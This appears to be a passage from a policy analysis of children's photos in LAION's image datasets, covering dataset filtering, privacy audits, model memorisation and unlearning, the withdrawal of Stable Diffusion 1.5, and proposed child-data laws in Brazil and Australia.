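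Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) assembled *MONET*, a dataset of 103.8 million image-text pairs, of which 46.3 million came from LAION's original English list. They kept a LAION entry only if it also appeared in the "research-safe" version, and this filter removed 1.29 million images. LAION had intended people to clean old copies in much this way. They write that LAION's safety revision had flagged all of the removed images, which is probably too strong given how many entries disappeared from Re-LAION-5B without explanation.

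Aubin and colleagues then ran three detectors for explicit content over the combined pool, which included images from several other sources, and deleted every image that at least one detector flagged. This removed another 1.19 million images. The figure isn't an error rate for "research-safe", because they did not report how many of these images came from LAION and such a strict rule also discards harmless pictures. They also did not compare the images with lists of known abuse material. Finally, they manually checked the 100 images most similar to a small set of explicit ones and found nothing further to remove.

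How widely others use the dataset is unclear. Hugging Face lists 33 models as trained on the English "research-safe" file, but the list on LAION's page includes models last updated in October 2023, ten months before Re-LAION-5B came out, so some entries must refer to the old dataset. Download counts are a little more informative. In 2026 the English file's monthly downloads ranged from about 1,800 to 12,100, while the other two "research-safe" files had 158 and 82.

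## Han's assessment: unfound photos, trained models and private datasets

On 3 September 2024, four days after LAION released Re-LAION-5B, Human Rights Watch called the removal of the photos "a positive step" and said it proved that children's personal data can be taken out of AI training sets. But it also said that "serious concerns remain": many more identifiable children probably still appeared in the dataset, the pictures' influence could not be removed from models trained on the old version, and the private datasets that AI companies build "continue to go unexamined".

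### Photos that nobody has found

The removal showed that LAION could delete a child's photo from its list once somebody had supplied the link, but finding the photos is harder. Hash lists worked for abuse images because child protection organisations fingerprint the ones they find. Nobody keeps such a list of ordinary family photos, so LAION can remove one only after a person or a program has noticed the child in it.

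Han told Roytburg in June 2024 that she had asked LAION to prevent future collection of children's data and to regularly remove such data from the dataset. She said LAION had not "responded or committed to either of those things". LAION's spokesman did not address the requests directly and spoke about illegal material instead.

Re-LAION-5B contains no new photos of children, but only because LAION added no new links. On regular removal, LAION recorded deleting the links Han had sent and announced no further searches.

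A random sample can give an idea of how many photos remain. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* used one to audit DataComp CommonPool, a similar dataset released in 2023 as a follow-up to LAION-5B. CommonPool lists 12.8 billion images and also comes from Common Crawl. Its makers say it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. In April 2025 the auditors downloaded a random 0.1% of its entries, 12.8 million in all. Keyword searches turned up children's birth certificates, a child's passport, and a photo of an unconscious child in a hospital bed with the child's full name and condition in the caption.

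CommonPool's download tool blurs faces by default. To test it, the auditors ran a second face detector on 100,000 random entries and checked by hand the 1,445 pictures in which only the second detector had found a face. Of these, 854 showed real people, and 48 of the 854 clearly showed a child under 13. The auditors estimated from the 854 that the tool misses faces in at least 100 million images across the full dataset. They did not make a separate estimate for children, but the same arithmetic gives:

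48 / 100,000 × 12.8 billion ≈ 6.1 million photos

The estimate is based on only 48 cases, so the true number could be about 30% higher or lower. Most of the missed faces were very small, so many of these children would be hard to recognise. But the estimate leaves out teenagers and the roughly one quarter of sampled pictures in which the blurring tool found a face.

LAION filtered its links differently, so the rate may not apply to Re-LAION-5B. Even at a tenth of that rate, the dataset would link to more than 250,000 photos of young children, compared with the 399 links Han reported. This estimate supports her concern better than her own sample does, because the sample was too selective to extrapolate from.

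A program could search for photos of children. Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Neglected Risks*, cite the Human Rights Watch findings and test a model that detects whether a picture shows a child. On 1,364 Brazilian Instagram photos that they had labelled by hand, the version that missed the fewest children found 99% of the pictures with children but also flagged 24% of those without. On 100,000 photos from Open Images, a public research collection, it found 72% of the pictures labelled as showing children and flagged 16% of the others. Some of those errors were mistakes in the collection's labels, which described many adult women as girls.

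If the model wrongly flagged 16% of Re-LAION-5B, LAION would lose nearly 900 million harmless entries. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the test pictures without children were unusually difficult. They mostly showed adults, or the researchers had picked them to confuse the model. When Caetano and colleagues ran it on 272,245 Instagram pictures, it flagged 15% of them, less than a 24% error rate alone would have produced. A filter like this would still miss some pictures of children, but it would remove far more of them than waiting for reports would.

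LAION has since turned to audio and video. *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina et al., 2026) describes a dataset of 1.3 billion links to videos on YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion, again taken from Common Crawl. The researchers applied no additional safety filters during collection because the platforms already moderate harmful content. But that moderation doesn't exclude a video of a toddler's birthday party, which breaks no platform rule. Some of the photos Han found were stills from family YouTube videos with few views. "People & Blogs" is the largest category among the videos LAION downloaded, at 22%, although it covers much more than family life.

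The new dataset also makes LAION's advice to delete pictures at their source less effective. Besides listing links, Hochlehnert and colleagues downloaded and kept 80 million videos, which research institutions can obtain after accepting LAION's terms. If a parent deletes a video from YouTube, any copy in that collection remains.

In other respects the new dataset is an improvement. LAION released it only for non-commercial research, whereas it had only advised against commercial use of Re-LAION-5B. Its captions come from models that describe each clip in a few words, so they are less likely to repeat a child's name from a web page. However, Han had asked for children to be left out, and the paper's account of how LAION collected the videos includes no step to do that.

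### What a trained model keeps

In its July 2024 release on Australia, Human Rights Watch wrote that current models "cannot forget data they were trained on", even if someone later removes the data from the training set. It added that this could particularly harm Indigenous Australians, because many First Nations peoples restrict the reproduction of photos of the dead during mourning. The problem is more serious if a model has memorised a photo closely enough to reproduce it than if the photo only helped it learn what children look like in general.

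Human Rights Watch said that models, including those trained on LAION-5B, could reproduce "identical copies" of their training material, such as medical records and photos of real people. LAION disputed that models could reproduce personal data verbatim. Information Age reported that LAION denied the models could leak private information or "easily" reproduce identical copies.

In its submission to the Australian Senate, Human Rights Watch gave *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, as its main source for this claim. Carlini's team took the captions of the 350,000 images that appeared most often in Stable Diffusion's training data and had the model generate 500 pictures from each caption. Among the resulting 175 million pictures, they found close copies of about 100 training images, most of which had appeared in the training data at least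 100 times.

This shows that such models can reproduce training images, but it also supports LAION's claim that they do not do so easily. A family photo usually appears at only one or two web addresses. When Carlini and colleagues tried to extract 10,000 of the most unusual images in Stable Diffusion's training data, they recovered none. Google's Imagen, however, reproduced three of 500 unusual images, even though each of the three had appeared only once in its training data. The reference to medical records has weaker support, because the article that Human Rights Watch cites for it describes an artist finding photos from medical records in a training dataset, not a model reproducing them.

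A failed attempt to extract a photo also doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised it. The 2023 method needed the original captions, but according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, researchers have since trained Stable Diffusion further so that it reproduces training images without them. Further training can also make a model leak more of what it had already memorised. Hobbyists routinely train Stable Diffusion further, so tests of the original model may understate the risk.

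Han has a stronger case about the model's general ability to depict children. She told Roytburg that the photos she found "absolutely contributed" to its ability to produce realistic images of Brazilian children, including explicit ones. Those 170 photos alone can't have made much difference, because a model trained without them would probably draw Brazilian children about equally well. But the model learned to draw children from pictures like these, and, as Thiel told Hendrix, such models are very good at combining concepts. In its September statement, Human Rights Watch said the harm was that photos of some children helped to train models that people used to make explicit deepfakes of other children.

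Particular deepfakes are harder to tie to LAION-5B. In June 2024, about 50 girls from a Melbourne school reported explicit deepfakes, but Information Age noted that it was unclear which system the alleged offender had used. Thiel, however, told Hendrix in December 2023 of at least five recent cases in which models apparently derived from Stable Diffusion had been used to make explicit images of schoolchildren.

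Human Rights Watch's statement that models cannot forget goes too far. A developer can train a new model without the unwanted photos, though this is expensive. Researchers are also developing unlearning methods, which adjust an existing model to weaken the influence of chosen data. In *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2025), Silas Alberti and colleagues reported that their method reduced memorisation in Stable Diffusion for nearly 90% of the prompts they tested.

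A method like this might stop a model from reproducing a known photo of someone who has died, which would help with the mourning restrictions. It would not help with photos that nobody has identified, and it changes only the copy of the model that the developer runs it on. Using it on one child's photo would also leave the model able to depict children in general.

### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

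Thiel considered the models a bigger problem than the dataset. He told Hendrix that "the majority of the harm is really in the models" and that there were probably thousands based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, many of which users had trained to produce explicit content. In his study, he recommended that platforms stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, wherever feasible. When LAION released the revised dataset, he again called for "tainted models" to be withdrawn, according to ABC News.

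The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION's release and more than eight months after the Stanford study. Runway told reporters that the removal was a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer actively maintained. Days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still public. The timing suggests that his question had some effect, but Runway did not say so.

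The model remained available after its removal, because other users soon put a copy back on Hugging Face and people who had already downloaded it could still use and share it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block prompts or replace the model for everyone, but Runway had no such control over copies on other people's computers. Even Thiel did not want every copy to disappear, because he thought some researchers still needed to study how the abuse images had affected the model.

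### Datasets that outsiders cannot examine

Human Rights Watch acknowledged that it could do its research only because LAION's dataset was open. LAION made the same point in its own defence in its August announcement, arguing that openness is the safest approach because anyone can inspect a dataset and help correct it. Han's work is a good example, since she was an outsider and LAION removed the links she found.

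LAION's other argument is that openness lets people find their own pictures and have them taken down, but openness helps researchers like Han more than it helps the families in the pictures. LAION-5B once had a website where people could search for pictures of themselves, but *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* reports that it was no longer accessible in 2025. Its code was still available, but running it takes technical skill. The auditors also point out that strangers can use the same kind of tool to gather information about a person.

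Openness also exposes LAION to criticism that companies with private datasets avoid. The auditors acknowledge that audits like theirs might encourage developers to disclose less, but add that developers were already secretive. Thiel told Hendrix that newer versions of Stable Diffusion had become somewhat safer, but that some were released with less information about their training data. He wanted companies with closed models to open their training data to public audits too, which would address Human Rights Watch's concern about private datasets more directly than any change LAION can make to its own datasets.

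### A legal ban on scraping children's data

Human Rights Watch instead concludes that governments should pass laws. Human Rights Watch (2024) asked the United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child to urge Brazil to prohibit the scraping of children's personal data into AI systems. As in Australia, it also wanted a ban on manipulating children's likenesses, and it asked for a way for harmed children to seek a remedy. Several American states were already banning deepfake nudes of minors, but Han told Roytburg that lawmakers should go further and keep children's data out of AI systems completely.

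A ban would have the advantage of covering private datasets as well as LAION's, without depending on parents to find their own photos. But a developer who collects billions of images can't tell which ones show children without checking them all, and Caetano's results suggest that even a good detector would miss some. So, taken literally, the ban would rule out most indiscriminate scraping of images. Regulators would also have to inspect private datasets to enforce it, so it would work best alongside the audits Thiel proposed.

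Existing law already covers some of this. Han told Roytburg that Brazil prohibits processing children's personal data without a guardian's consent, although Human Rights Watch considers the country's data protection law insufficient for children. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* explains that the European Union's GDPR protects personal data even when it is publicly accessible. An explicit ban would make it harder for developers to argue that their use is lawful, but it would not make violations easier to detect.

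In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority used existing law to temporarily ban Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, from training AI on its Brazilian users' personal data. According to Human Rights Watch, the authority cited the risks to children and the expectations people had when they shared their data, arguments the group had also made. The authority lifted the ban at the end of August after Meta accepted conditions, but Meta still could not use data from users under 18.

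When Human Rights Watch published its September statement, Brazil's Senate was about to consider a bill on children's rights online. Congress passed it in 2025 as the Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent. The law regulates digital products and services aimed at children or that children are likely to use. It may not cover a list of image links made for researchers.

Australia published a draft of its Children's Online Privacy Code in March 2026 and expected to finalise it later that year. At the end of July, Human Rights Watch was still asking for an explicit ban on scraping, which suggests the draft did not contain one.
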